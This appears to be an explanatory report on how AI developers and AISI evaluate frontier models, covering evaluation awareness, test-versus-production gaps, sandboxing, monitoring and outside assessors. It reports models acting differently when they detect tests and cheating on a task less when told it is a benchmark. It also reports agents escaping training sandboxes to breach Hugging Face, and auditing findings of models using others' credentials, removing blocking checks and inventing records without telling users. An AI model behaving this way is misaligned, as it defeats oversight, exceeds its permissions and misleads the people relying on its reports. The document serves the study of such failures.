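The GPT-6.2 card also reports that the new Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Such awareness is one of the main reasons old tests lose value. In early December, OpenAI explained in *How we measure alignment* that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, or obstacles that somebody seems to have put there as a test. A test that looked realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next, so the same test can measure different things in each.

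In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations taken from anonymised Codex records. All six respected warnings less often in the test, contrary to the expectation that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study found a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points between test and real use. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, compared with only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

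A model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the right purpose raised the score substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

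Given these figures, a model's test score could improve without any change in its respect for warnings. Suppose an old version guesses the purpose correctly half the time and is wrong in this way the other half. Its expected score is about 42%. If a new version guesses correctly 80% of the time but is otherwise identical, its expected score is about 54%. A developer might take this 12-point rise as evidence of better alignment and relax a safeguard.

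The test still had some value, because models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use. But the study covered only six models, and the match between test cases and real ones was approximate.

Models from another company may react differently. In a tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%, but reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The experiment used a single task, but on that task, results from Fable 5.1 would have wrongly suggested that such hints hardly matter for its successor.

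Basing tests on real work helps only partly. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may still recognise a simulation built from real conversations when another model invents the tools' replies. The comparison of 54,218 Codex tasks was also a simulation, so its reassuring result needs checking against live use. In proposals published on 29 September, OpenAI recommended that developers track how often models in training recognise tests, and set limits beyond which work must stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

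Tests of ability can also go out of date when newer models are more capable. On 1 December AISI reported results from its hardest simulated company network, which it had built without planting a route for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. An argument that OpenAI's models could not break into such a network would therefore have stopped being valid with the next generation.

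The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position than intended. The result therefore does not show that the models could break into any well-defended company. The success rate can no longer distinguish the two Astra versions, but the time taken can, as the median run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

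### A separate review at each stage

OpenAI's November rule addresses part of this problem by requiring a model to pass a safety review before each new stage of use. Each review considers the model and its safeguards together, because the same safeguard functions differently in research, in use by employees and after public release.

During research, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It has decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to escape, to test whether the sandbox can contain their current abilities. When employees later give a model access to the internet, internal messages and company code, the sandbox can no longer provide most of the protection, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding systems. As with the Therac-20, a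 clean record in the sandbox may be due to the protection, so it doesn't establish that the model is safe without it.

A public release also changes who can use the model. In November OpenAI limited its most capable cybersecurity model to approved security teams. Two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale. OpenAI says it gave those models its strongest safeguards yet. The general release therefore relied on filters and monitoring, while the earlier release had relied partly on restricting who could use the model. Reviewers who looked only at capability would have missed this difference.

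### Signs that the lessons helped

OpenAI has some good evidence that it learned from the Hugging Face intrusion. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have given staff more than 30 hours to stop them before they breached Hugging Face.

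Replaying a known incident is an easy test for a monitor whose designers already know what happened, just as replayed jailbreaks were an easy test for the later Gemma models. The September incident is better evidence because it was new and the alert came even sooner. Neither result shows how well the monitoring would work against a model trying to hide its actions.

OpenAI is also looking for failures that nobody has seen before. It gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to change tasks, watch how a model responds and try again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and adds a new test that later versions must also take. AISI thinks information from past incidents is valuable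 for this work, but it calls detecting novel failures an urgent and unsolved problem.

OpenAI has mostly been judging its own progress, but on 16 November it signed agreements for four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will investigate, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against the company.

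In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman promised in September, when he said they would have the same access as an employee. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
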